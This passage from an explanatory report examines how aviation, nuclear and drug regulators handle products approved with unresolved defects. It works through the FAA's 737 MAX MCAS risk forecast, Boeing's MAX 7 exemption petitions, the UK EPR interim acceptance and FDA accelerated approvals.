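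The FAA then assessed the remaining risk with TARAM. The most detailed account is in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff were highly critical of the FAA, but the main figures come from the agency's own documents and briefings.

The assessment, dated 3 December, assumed that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly if MCAS activated wrongly. It predicted that if nobody corrected MCAS, an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in 30 years, even with the directive in force. A review board in Seattle considered the forecast on 11 December. The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

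By March 2019, Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another MCAS activation, killing 157 people.

The FAA could forecast 15 crashes without expecting one before July. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the forecast would equal one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. A fleet of 387 accumulates about 226 aircraft-years in seven months, so the chance of a crash before the fix was roughly 2 per cent. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the rate would be about 3.5 crashes per 100 million flight hours. The European table would allow an average of 17 months to correct a defect with that rate, and the fleet was too small for the cap to apply.

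The FAA's guidelines give less support for waiting. A 2 per cent chance of a crash with about 190 deaths means four or five expected deaths, compared with a guideline of three, or one after a fatal airline crash. The fleet, at about 300 aircraft that winter, would have reached one expected death around two months after the board met, about a month before the second crash. The guideline figures come from the 2025 draft, so they don't establish that the FAA broke its own guidelines in 2018. They do suggest that its forecast already warranted a faster correction or stronger interim limits.

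The forecast itself was also open to doubt. The draft handbook tells analysts to check a model by using it to predict past accidents. The MAX had been in service for 17 months when the Lion Air aircraft crashed, and the fleet had flown at most about 340 aircraft-years by then. At the forecast rate, the expected number of crashes in that time was less than 0.04, but one had occurred.

The FAA could reasonably answer that crews were better prepared after the directive. In that case, the forecast assumed that a reminder to pilots would make the aircraft almost 30 times safer. The second crash came after only about another 113 aircraft-years, and a crash that soon had roughly a 1 in 85 chance at the forecast rate. One early crash would not refute the model, but two are strong evidence that the true rate was much higher.

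FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson, who took office after these events, told the committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. He later wrote that after that crash the FAA knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down, and that it had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended relying on crews by saying that "pilots are part of the system". This applies to every airliner and doesn't establish how often crews will successfully handle a particular fault.

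### Where the calculations are weak

The allowed time is inversely proportional to the estimated rate, so if the estimate is ten times too low, the allowed time is ten times too long. For a new defect, the estimate is often an engineer's judgement. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found no explicit FAA guidance on how decision-makers should treat uncertainty in the results. In practice, decision-makers considered single best estimates without a range.

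The 2025 draft partly addresses this by recommending that analysts repeat the calculation with high and low inputs when uncertainty is great. But the FAA still tells them not to use deliberately cautious estimates, because inflating one risk could divert limited resources from another. This is a good argument when the agency is ranking defects that compete for the same engineers, but it is less convincing when the agency is deciding whether passengers should keep flying, because an estimate that is too low can lead to deaths. For that decision, the board should at least see how long the risk could be carried under the upper-bound estimate.

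Human error is particularly hard to represent with one number. The MAX assessment used a fixed figure of 1 in 100 for crew failure, although the likelihood of failure depends on training, workload, cockpit warnings and whether pilots know that the system exists. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would recognise and react to this kind of fault within four seconds. The assessment allowed ten, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), which reported remarks by the chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

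One simulator run can't establish a failure rate, but it was a reason to test more crews. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 crew in 100 would fail takes about 300 crews without a failure, by the zero-failure bound. These would have to be ordinary airline crews who didn't know what was coming. If 10 in 100 had failed, the FAA would have forecast about 150 crashes instead of 15, and the chance of one before July would have been about one in five. The European allowance would have fallen from 17 months to less than two.

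The calculation can also go wrong when one event makes another more likely. Analysts usually multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to an accident. If two steps each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000 when they are independent, but it can be as high as 1 in 100 when one cause produces both. For example, a false sensor reading might make an aircraft pitch down and also set off warnings that distract the crew from the correct response. The FAA suggests that analysts consult its specialists when probabilities are not independent, but this only helps if the analysts notice the connection.

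Boeing considered a similar case for the MAX, in which one sensor fails and the other then gives a false reading. It did not evaluate this case in the simulator because it judged the combination extremely improbable. That judgement is safe only if the two sensors are unlikely to fail for a shared reason, such as damage from the same flock of birds or the same maintenance mistake.

Finally, airlines and manufacturers may treat a maximum time as an entitlement. The FAA states that its guideline is a maximum, not a target, and that operators should correct the defect as soon as reasonably practical. If a repair is ready in two months, an allowance of six is no reason to delay it. But an airline has an incentive to wait for scheduled maintenance, and a manufacturer has an incentive to wait for its next software release, and both can cite the official six-month figure to justify waiting.

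The FAA measures risk during the correction period from the day its board decides that mandatory action is necessary. If the board had found the 737 navigation fault unsafe in October 2026, the 23 months since WestJet discovered it would not have counted against the allowance. An aircraft with three overlapping defects can also be within the limit for each while carrying three times the risk intended for one episode. An authority can reduce both problems by counting exposure from the first credible report and keeping a running total for each fleet.

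## Choosing between refusal, exemption, limits and approval in stages

Even if a calculation shows that exposing the public to a known risk for six months is acceptable, the authority must still find a legal form of approval whose requirements the product meets with the fault unresolved. Most of the options below come from American aviation law, and the example of approval in stages comes from British nuclear regulation.

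| Option | What the authority must find | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold approval | The applicant has not shown compliance, or a feature makes the product unsafe | A serious fault with no dependable protection until the repair |
| Equivalent level of safety | Other factors compensate for the unmet rule | A shortfall that a different safeguard can permanently offset |
| Time-limited exemption | Relief from the rule is in the public interest and safety will not suffer | A low-risk shortfall with a well-understood repair |
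| Operating limitation | The product complies and is safe within the limit | A known trigger that users can reliably avoid |
| Provisional certificate | The aircraft is safe within its limits, though proof of compliance is incomplete | Training, demonstrations and further tests before passenger service |
| Restricted certificate | The aircraft is safe for a special purpose, within its limits | Work such as crop spraying |
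| Approval in stages | The evidence supports the next step | A fault whose frequency or effects are still uncertain |

### What each option requires

Withholding approval is the default if the applicant has not proved its case. It prevents exposure to the fault and gives the applicant a strong commercial reason to finish the repair. But people go on using whatever the new product would have replaced, and if that is just as risky, the delay makes nobody safer.

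The FAA accepts an equivalent level of safety only if something already compensates for the unmet rule. For example, a cargo door might lack a required second latch but have a sensor that prevents the cabin from pressurising unless the single latch has closed fully. The sensor might count as compensation, but a plan to fit the second latch next year would not, because it protects no one in the meantime. The acceptance has no expiry date, so it suits a lasting alternative to the rule better than a fault awaiting repair.

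Federal law allows the FAA to exempt an applicant from a safety rule if it finds that doing so is in the public interest. Under the agency's procedural rules, the applicant must explain how the public would benefit, and either why the exemption would not adversely affect safety or how the aircraft would be at least as safe as the rule would make it. An expiry date limits how long people are exposed to the risk, but the applicant must still make both arguments. Even with an exemption from a design rule, the aircraft still needs the separate safety finding in section 21.21.

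Operating limitations are quick and cheap to impose, and pilots must obey them by law. Their value depends on how hard they are to break by accident. A ban on taking off with a valve jammed open works well, because staff can check the valve on the ground. A rule that relies on a pilot remembering to turn off a switch within minutes, with no warning light, is much weaker.

Provisional and restricted certificates rarely help an airline. American operating rules limit provisionally certified aircraft mainly to tests, crew training and demonstrations, and bar restricted-category aircraft from carrying paying passengers. European law also has a restricted type certificate for designs that fall short of the full requirements but are adequately safe for their intended use.

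### Approving part of a repair

Sometimes a manufacturer can fix part of a fault quickly but needs much longer for the rest. Under the European rules, a manufacturer that changes a certified design must show that the changed product meets the applicable requirements. If a defect needs two changes, the aircraft will not comply until both are in place, so a literal reading of the rules would prevent EASA from approving one change before the other is ready. Airlines would then have to fly the aircraft with neither change until both were ready.

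EASA's *Interpretation to 21.A.3B(c)(1)* (2018), a certification memorandum, allows the agency to approve a partial repair if the change makes the affected area safer and the manufacturer has identified and planned the remaining changes, on a timescale that EASA accepts. Other measures, such as inspections or limits on use, must cover the remaining non-compliance. For example, suppose a pump overheats because its casing is too thin and its temperature sensor reads low. The manufacturer could fit a better sensor in March and a new casing in December, as long as airlines inspected the pumps in between.

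The memorandum is not binding, and it covers only faults found in service that have led to an unsafe condition. Its reasoning doesn't apply to a first approval, because an authority can keep passengers off an uncertified aircraft until the repair is complete.

### The 737 MAX 7 engine anti-ice system

In 2023 Boeing asked the FAA to certify the MAX 7 with a fault that could cause the front of an engine housing to break off. The FAA had already limited how pilots used the anti-ice system on the MAX 8 and MAX 9 because of the same fault. Boeing proposed the same limit for the MAX 7 and a time-limited exemption.

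The 737 MAX's engine anti-ice system heats the inner barrel, which is the inside wall of the engine's air inlet, so that ice can't build up there. Older 737s have metal inlets, but the MAX has carbon composite ones. In cloud, water striking the inlet absorbs some of the heat. The FAA explained in an August 2023 airworthiness directive that using the system for more than five minutes in dry air can heat the barrel beyond its design limit at certain combinations of altitude, air temperature and engine speed. The barrel can then fail and the inlet can break away. Debris could depressurise the cabin, or hit the wing or tail and cause the pilots to lose control. Even if they kept control, the extra drag could use up the fuel before they reached an airport.

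Flight tests and analysis revealed the fault, and the FAA knew of no inlet that had failed in service. It ordered airlines to add a limit to the flight manual prohibiting crews from using engine anti-ice in flight unless they are in icing conditions or expect them. Airlines also had to stop dispatching aircraft with an anti-ice valve locked open. The FAA estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft, or $34,170 for all 402 on the US register. It called the directive an interim action while Boeing developed a modification.

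For aircraft in service, the main alternative was to ground them. John Cox, a pilot and independent safety consultant, considered the limit probably the best available compromise, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules*. But the cockpit gave crews no indication that the system should be off. Cox also saw the opposite risk, that a crew flying in and out of cloud tops might turn the system off, get distracted and let ice build up, which the engine would ingest when they turned the system back on.

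#### Boeing's petition and the objections

In November 2023 Boeing asked for a temporary exemption until 31 May 2026 so that it could develop and certify a permanent repair, which it planned to fit to the whole MAX fleet later. The request covered rules including the one on system failures and their probabilities, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2023).

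Boeing argued that a breakup of the inlet was extremely improbable. It cited a quantitative risk assessment and the fleet's record of more than 6.5 million flight hours since 2017, with no reports of parts breaking away because an inlet overheated. It said a breakup would require several independent system failures under specific conditions. It also argued that the MAX 7 would be no less safe than the MAX 8 and MAX 9, which were flying passengers under the same limit.

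Joe Jacobsen and Mike Dostert, two retired FAA safety engineers, disputed the claim about multiple failures, saying that a pilot only had to forget to turn the system off. Dostert added that this one mistake could damage both engines at once. The two men advise the Foundation for Aviation Safety, a lobbying group that a Boeing whistleblower set up, so they were not neutral. But the FAA's description supports them, because the fault it describes occurs in ordinary use of a working system, with no earlier malfunction. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the American Airlines pilots' union, told the newspaper that it was not uncommon for pilots of other aircraft to leave the system on by mistake.

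#### What the service record could prove

Under the zero-failure bound, Boeing's 6.5 million hours are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4.6 in 10 million per hour, 460 times the target of 1 in a billion for a catastrophic failure condition. Proving the target rate from service experience alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 2,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 500 years to fly that many hours.

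The new limit should reduce the rate, since crews flew most of those hours without it. If it prevented nine out of ten risky uses, the bound would fall to 4.6 in 100 million, still 46 times the target. To meet the target, it would have to prevent about 998 of every 1,000, which would be hard to achieve if crews had to rely on memory alone.

The record also covers only the last step towards an accident. Heat can weaken an inlet without breaking it off, and Boeing was still inspecting in-service aircraft for such damage while the FAA considered the petition.

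The true rate may have been far below the bound, but Boeing needed its risk assessment to show that. The assessment could be right only if crews rarely left the system on in the dangerous conditions, or if the inlet usually survived when they did. The service record somewhat supports the second possibility. Cox had run the system for long periods on older 737s, and if MAX crews did the same before the directive, many inlets must have survived it. The number is unknown because the danger arises only at certain altitudes, temperatures and engine speeds.

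The record was also not enough to justify the period Boeing requested, even under the more lenient European standard for aircraft already in service. A MAX 7 delivered in early 2024 would have flown about 7,000 hours by the end of May 2026. The European standard allows that many hours only if the defect causes no more than about 2 catastrophes per 100 million hours, which is less than a twentieth of the upper bound from the record.

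#### Comparison with the MAX 8 and MAX 9

An applicant that claims equal safety must compare its aircraft with one that meets the rule. Boeing's comparison with the MAX 8 and MAX 9 could not show equal safety because those models had the same fault. Cox also distinguished between finding an unsafe condition in an existing fleet and finding one before certification, and he recommended that the FAA deny the request.

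Withholding approval from the MAX 7 might not reduce passengers' exposure to the fault, though, because an airline waiting for it might fly more MAX 8s, which have the same fault. Exposure would fall only to the extent that airlines used aircraft without the fault, such as older 737s. The stronger reason to withhold approval was that it gave Boeing a commercial incentive to finish the repair.

The FAA would also have had trouble reconciling approval with its earlier finding. In August, it had called this fault an unsafe condition and described the flight-manual limit as an interim action. Boeing's petition did not cover the separate safety finding, so to certify the MAX 7, the agency would still have had to conclude that the same limit made a new aircraft safe.

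#### Withdrawal and redesign

The FAA never ruled on the petition. Boeing withdrew it in January 2024, as The Air Current's *Boeing withdraws exemption request for 737 Max 7 inlet de-icing system* reported, and promised to incorporate an engineering solution during certification. Senator Tammy Duckworth had pressured the company to do so, according to Jalopnik's *Boeing Pulls Request For Safety Exemption, Decides To Make Planes Safer Instead*.

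Boeing expected the redesign to take a year. In July 2024 it announced that it had chosen a design, but a year later its engineers were still evaluating options, FlightGlobal reported. Flight tests of the new system were over by June 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing* (2026). The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring a redesigned system that prevents the inlet from overheating.

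If Boeing had received the exemption and worked at the same pace, the exemption would have expired two months before that date. MAX 7s would already have been carrying passengers and would still have needed the retrofit, so the FAA would have had to choose between grounding them and extending the exemption. A fixed deadline might have made Boeing work faster, but the redesign took about two and a half years even though Boeing already had a strong reason to hurry, since it could not deliver a single MAX 7 without the repair.

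### Exemptions that the FAA granted

Boeing had more success with two other MAX 7 petitions. One concerned the electronics unit for the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that pilots extend for take-off and landing. Boeing asked for relief until 1 March 2027 so it could make design changes, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2023). In AirInsight's *Boeing asks exemption for MAX 7 design change*, a Boeing spokesperson described the new software as a minor update that simplified maintenance and did not affect any in-flight function.

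The FAA granted this exemption on 25 August 2023, according to BoltFlight, an aviation news site. It attributes the problem to an error in a test that mechanics run on the ground. Boeing had to submit retrofit instructions by 1 August 2025, and no MAX 7 could fly after 1 March 2027 without the updated unit. In June 2025 Boeing asked to move the 2027 deadline to March 2029, because it had tied the repair to certification of the delayed MAX 10. BoltFlight is a weak source, but the 2027 deadline matches Boeing's petition.

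When the FAA certified the MAX 7, it said the aircraft complied with all applicable requirements and did not mention the exemption. An exempted rule no longer applies, so the statement could be true with an exemption in force. It therefore doesn't show whether the FAA granted the extension or whether Boeing still needed it.

The other petition concerned the stall management yaw damper, which supplies data for the MAX's stall warnings. Boeing had adjusted the damper's software to suit the MAX 7's shorter fuselage, and later discovered that the unit did not meet the rules on withstanding lightning and radiation. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing told the FAA that a failure caused by this could make the rudder oscillate, which the FAA classed as catastrophic. The agency still granted an exemption in September 2023, because it agreed with Boeing that the failure was "not a practical possibility".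 Boeing had to submit retrofit instructions by August 2025, and no aircraft could fly after 1 March 2027 without the retrofit.

Boeing later gave up this exemption, apparently because it had fixed the problem, but it filed another request concerning the same unit in January 2025. This time it cited more than 270 million flight hours on the MAX and the previous generation of 737s, FlightGlobal reported. That record is over 40 times longer than the one for the anti-ice system. Even if it contained no relevant failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.1 in 100 million per hour, 11 times the target for a catastrophic failure condition. Boeing would still need engineering evidence to show that the unit met that target.

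In these two cases, the FAA accepted a fault that had no effect in flight and one that required lightning or radiation to trigger. Safety did not depend on a pilot remembering to do something in either case, but it did with the anti-ice fault. Whether safety depends on a pilot's memory may be a better guide than severity alone to when an exemption is acceptable. However, the FAA did not rule on the anti-ice petition, so it is uncertain whether it would have applied this test.

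Other manufacturers use exemptions in the same way. In 2023 the FAA published Dassault's request for relief from some crew-alerting rules until September 2027, while the company changed the design of its Falcon 6X business jet and retrofitted existing aircraft.

An authority considering an exemption should allow for the repair taking longer than the applicant predicts. In 2022 the FAA gave Boeing until March 2027 to finalise changes to the engine housings of some 777s, and gave operators another year to fit them. It later moved these dates to March 2029 and March 2033, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Extends Deadline For Pratt-Powered 777 Mods*. Boeing had asked for until March 2038 for part of the work, but the FAA refused. These aircraft were already in service, so keeping the original dates could have grounded them. The same applies to a new model with an exemption once airlines depend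 on it.

### Interim acceptance of the UK EPR reactor

British nuclear regulators can recognise an applicant's progress without exposing anyone to the unresolved faults, as they did for the UK EPR, a reactor design from the French companies EDF and AREVA. In a generic design assessment, the regulators review a design separately from any particular site, so that the designers can make changes before construction. The process began in 2007 with a deadline of mid-2011, set mainly for national energy security, according to World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011). About halfway through, it became clear that some technical issues would still be open at the deadline.

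The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which assessed safety and security, had published guidance on what to do in that case. According to its *Summary of the detailed design assessment* (2011), ONR would accept the design if it was fully content and reject it if it was not content. If it was largely content, it could issue an interim acceptance with a list of unresolved issues. These had to be significant but resolvable, and the companies had to supply a credible plan for resolving each one. ONR reviewed the proposed work, methods and timetables, asked for amendments, and then published the issues and plans.

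The Office for Nuclear Regulation granted interim acceptance to the UK EPR reactor design on 14 December 2011, with 31 issues open. Its *Interim Design Acceptance Confirmation for the UK EPR™ Reactor* (2011) lists them all and makes the acceptance valid for ten years. The issues ranged from the effects of dropped loads to the lessons of the Fukushima accident that March. Westinghouse's rival AP1000 design received interim acceptance at the same time with 51 issues open, according to The Engineer's *Two UK nuclear reactor plans receive interim acceptance*.

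The interim acceptance did not permit any construction. ONR said it would not consent to safety-related construction of the nuclear island, the part of the plant that includes the reactor, until the companies had resolved all 31 issues and it had issued a final acceptance. A company wanting to build would also need a site licence.

#### How ONR closed the issues

The work on internal flooding shows why ONR treated gaps in the evidence as possible safety problems. ONR had found that the companies' safety claims were inconsistent with the possible sources of floodwater. The companies submitted a new analysis, but ONR rejected their assumption that certain pipes more than 50 millimetres wide would leak rather than break completely. When the companies repeated the analysis with complete breaks, they found several systems whose failure could flood more than one of the backup safety systems. They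 responded with three design changes, one of which replaced seven manual valves with motorised ones and added four more, so that the plant could shut off a leak automatically.

Before closing an issue, ONR required written confirmation that it had received and reviewed all the agreed information, that the companies had answered its technical queries and identified every relevant modification, and that the response was adequate. A separate internal panel then challenged the conclusion and made the final decision. ONR closed the first issue on 28 March 2012 and the last on 7 December, according to its *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012). It issued the final acceptance on 13 December. It could do so only once it had closed all 31 issues (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2013).

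This account comes from the regulator, so it can't show whether an outside reviewer would have been equally satisfied. But the companies made 82 design changes during the assessment, 54 of them in the final year of work on the open issues, which suggests that they had to do more than improve their documents. The changes included a backup safety control system that does not use computers.

ONR accepted the design changes in principle and left their detailed development to the next phase, so an issue could be closed before anyone had built or tested the solution. It also left less urgent matters, called assessment findings, for the future operator to address. Even after the final acceptance, construction required specific permission under the site licence.

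The companies revised some of their delivery dates during 2012. The delay put nobody at risk, and ONR did not have to shut anything down. If Boeing had missed the date in an anti-ice exemption, passengers would have remained at risk until Boeing completed the repair or the FAA grounded the aircraft.

Interim acceptance is easier to use for reactors than for aircraft. A power station takes years to plan and build, so its developers benefit from knowing early which parts of the design the regulator has accepted. An aircraft manufacturer may already be building aircraft that it cannot deliver without approval, as Boeing was with the MAX 10. A published list of open faults would show customers how close the aircraft was to certification, but they still could not fly it.

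### The 777-9 and the market for an early stage

Approval in stages also works only if someone wants to use the product at the early stage. A twin-engine airliner needs a further approval, known as ETOPS, to fly routes that take it more than 60 minutes from a diversion airport, including many ocean crossings. An authority could certify an aircraft for other routes first and grant ETOPS approval later.

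Boeing has ruled out delivering the 777-9, its new long-haul model, before completing the ETOPS work. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg told Aviation Week in 2026 that customers wanted the aircraft with that approval. The original 777 already had ETOPS approval when it entered service, and its first commercial flight, from London to Washington, relied on it, according to Boeing's *Seventh 777-9 completes first flight* (2026).

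Lufthansa hopes to start flying the 777-9 in March 2027 and says it could use the aircraft on some initial routes without ETOPS. The early stage of approval would therefore have some value to at least one airline, but many others would get too little use from an expensive long-haul aircraft confined to such routes.

In July 2026 Boeing was still waiting for permission to begin ETOPS demonstrations, according to its *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). It expected the demonstrations to continue into 2027, after most other flight tests had finished. Boeing plans to follow the programme for an earlier 777 model, in which two aircraft made 38 flights totalling 267 hours. On one flight, the crew kept an engine shut down for almost six and a half hours.

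The ETOPS stage also gives the FAA a natural point to deal with a known fault. In January 2026, a durability problem emerged with a seal in the 777-9's engines. The FAA, Boeing and the engine manufacturer, GE Aerospace, must agree on a plan to correct it before the ETOPS demonstrations can begin. The requirement makes sense at this stage because an engine failure is most dangerous when the aircraft is hours from an airport. Flying shorter routes first could have provided evidence about how the seal wears in airline service, but Boeing decided not to deliver early, so the FAA will have to rely on tests and analysis instead.

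## Setting conditions and enforcing them

An authority that approves a product with a known fault usually gets the applicant to promise to finish a repair or a study by a certain date. This condition is harder to enforce once customers depend on the product, so its original wording matters a great deal.

The best figures on whether companies keep such promises come from drug approvals, because American regulators have approved hundreds of drugs on condition that the manufacturer later proves they work. With drugs, the unresolved issue is usually missing evidence rather than a defect, but regulators face much the same problem in enforcing the conditions.

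### The parts of an enforceable condition

An enforceable condition has five parts, any of which can fail: a named owner, a measurable end state, a deadline, a duty to report, and a consequence that takes effect without a new decision.

The owner of a condition should be the company able to do the work, and the condition should pass to anyone who takes over the approval. Ownership of drug applications is one of two common problems behind late trials, according to Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals, but then some follow-up trials lag*. An owner may also depend on another company's work. An airline can't fit a stronger engine housing until the manufacturer has designed one, so the FAA gave Boeing one date for the 777 changes and operators a later one.

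If the end state is vague, nobody can show that the company has missed it. A company told to "improve" a part complies by making any improvement at all. A precise end state can still be wrong if the company can reach it without removing the danger, and it can also go out of date. Medical Economics reports that the other common problem is progress in standard treatment. A trial comparing a new drug with an older one loses much of its value once doctors stop prescribing the older one.

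Deadlines are meant to limit exposure, but exposure depends on use, so a calendar date can be too loose for a product that sells quickly and needlessly tight for one whose launch slips. A single date several years away also lets a company fall behind without anyone noticing. Interim dates for finishing the design, ordering parts and taking delivery reveal a delay while there is still time to act.

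Reports to the authority should cover how much the product has been used, how often it has failed and how far the repair has progressed. Without a duty to report, the authority can lack even basic facts, such as the number of aircraft with the 2026 navigation fault. Reports are of little use if they only describe activity ("discussions with suppliers continue") or if nobody at the authority is assigned to read them.

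If permission ends automatically at the deadline, the company must persuade the authority to extend it. Otherwise, the authority must build a case for revoking it, often against the objections of the company and its customers. Automatic expiry is weaker when the authority can't tolerate the result. Boeing asked for two more years on the MAX 7 flap exemption long before its deadline. Authorities will find it easier to enforce a deadline if missing it returns the product to narrower use instead of stopping its use completely.

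### Conditional approval of medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants evidence that a drug helps patients before it goes on sale. Since 1992 the FDA has also offered accelerated approval.

1. The company shows that its drug treats a serious or life-threatening disease and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.
2. It runs a trial that measures a surrogate endpoint, meaning a result that should predict a benefit to patients but is not itself one. For cancer drugs this is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink.
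3. The FDA approves the drug if the surrogate result is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and doctors can start prescribing it.
4. The company agrees a timetable with the FDA for a confirmatory trial, which usually runs while the drug is on sale.
5. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval, or the company can do so itself.

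Many withdrawals cover only one use of a drug that stays on sale for others (AJMC, 2025). Doctors can still prescribe the drug for the withdrawn use, although the label no longer includes that use.

The European Union's equivalent is the conditional marketing authorisation, under Regulation 507/2006. A committee of the European Medicines Agency must find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, that it meets an unmet medical need, and that the company will probably be able to supply full data later. It must also find that the benefit of having the drug now outweighs the risk from the missing data. The European Commission then grants the authorisation with "specific obligations", such as completing a trial by a stated date.

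This authorisation lasts one year. The company must apply for renewal at least six months before it expires and report on its obligations. The committee then reassesses the drug's benefits and risks. Once the company has met the obligations, the Commission can grant a standard authorisation.

An American approval thus continues until someone ends it, unlike a European one, which lapses if it is not renewed. The difference is smaller in practice, because a European company that applies on time keeps its authorisation until the Commission decides, and the Regulation does not limit the number of renewals. But the committee has to look at an overdue study every year before recommending renewal, which makes the study harder to forget.

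### How often companies deliver

In the 2022 report *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to the end of 2021. By May 2022, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs covered by those 35 approvals.

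These figures are not enough to calculate what share of trials finish on time. The 35 late approvals are 13 per cent of all 278, but this is a minimum, because it leaves out trials that had already finished late and trials that were not yet due.

Later studies concentrate on cancer drugs, which made up more than 80 per cent of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). In JAMA (2024), Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 of these drugs, approved from 2013 to 2017, for more than five years each. The figures here come from *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary by AACR, the cancer research association where they presented the study. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues,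 2025) covered every cancer approval from 1992 to 2022 and checked its status in August 2024.

| Source | Approvals covered | Regular approval | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG | 278, all diseases, 1992–2021 | Not given | 13% | 37% with incomplete trials |
| AACR | 46, cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166, cancer, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
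| Naci and colleagues | 90, cancer, 2012–2020 | 57% | 18% | 26% |

The samples overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They do show that most cancer approvals end in regular approval, but not that the drugs work. In Liu's sample of 46 drugs, 29 gained regular approval but only 20 (43 per cent) demonstrated a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, so at least nine gained regular approval without demonstrating one.

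Liu and colleagues also examined 48 conversions from provisional to full approval between 2013 and 2023. They found that the FDA had based 40 per cent of them on longer survival and 44 per cent on a longer time before the disease worsened. It based another seven on tumour response, the kind of evidence that normally supports provisional approval, and converted one approval after a negative trial. Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, warned that the FDA gives up much of its leverage at conversion, because it then becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

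Improved survival is a hard standard to meet, and the FDA has reasons not to insist on it. Holding a cancer back can benefit a patient even if it doesn't lengthen life, and patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug, which hides any difference in survival. Seven of the 46 drugs also had trials still running. Even so, a confirmatory trial that measures another surrogate leaves much of the original question open.

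### How long failed drugs stay on sale

Tibau and colleagues found that the median time from accelerated approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years, and that a quarter of withdrawals took longer than about 7.9 years. Companies need part of that time to run the confirmatory trial, so the delay between a failed trial and withdrawal is a better measure of enforcement. One of the longest such delays involved hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011, its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

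The same drug was one of three that raised concerns in a later inspector general review of 24 drugs, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*. The other two were aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease, and eteplirsen. The FDA had approved all three despite doubts among its own reviewers, its advisory committees or both. According to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025), two of the three have left the market and the third's confirmatory trial is late.

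Withdrawals of cancer drugs seem to be getting faster. Over the period of Liu's study, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. At least some of the fall may be an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have spent 9.9 years on the market by the time the researchers looked. The time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6 over the same period.

A delay in confirming a product's benefit is evidence about the product itself. In data from Tibau and colleagues, drugs whose confirmatory trials showed a high benefit reached regular approval in a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning at first approval took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for those without one. One explanation is that companies have more reason to hurry when they expect good results. A more innocent one is that a large effect shows up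 after fewer deaths or relapses, so the trial can stop sooner. Either way, an authority that sees a deadline slip should lower its estimate of how well the product works.

### The 2022 reform

Congress gave the FDA more power over accelerated approvals in December 2022, through the Consolidated Appropriations Act. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. It must set the terms of the trial by the date of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months, and failing to pursue the trial with due diligence is now an offence. The Act also replaced the formal hearing on withdrawing an approval with a shorter procedure. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the agency could now withdraw approvals more quickly.

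The reform improves deadlines and reporting and speeds up withdrawal, but withdrawal still requires a new decision. Congress did not adopt the European rule that permission lapses by default.

The strongest evidence for requiring confirmatory trials to start early comes from before the reform. Tibau and colleagues report that, among drugs that gained regular approval, the median time from accelerated to regular approval was 2.8 years for those with a confirmatory trial already running at accelerated approval and 5.6 years for the others. Some of that gap arises because the clock starts at accelerated approval, when the early trials were already under way, but patients still spend less time on an unproven drug. A more serious problem is that companies that start early may be better organised or have better drugs, in which case forcing the others to start early would save less time than the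 gap between the two groups.

The effect of the reform is still largely unknown. Tibau and colleagues studied approvals from before it took hold, and a typical conversion takes three years, so drugs approved in 2023 have only reached the three-year mark in 2026.

### What patients gain from earlier access

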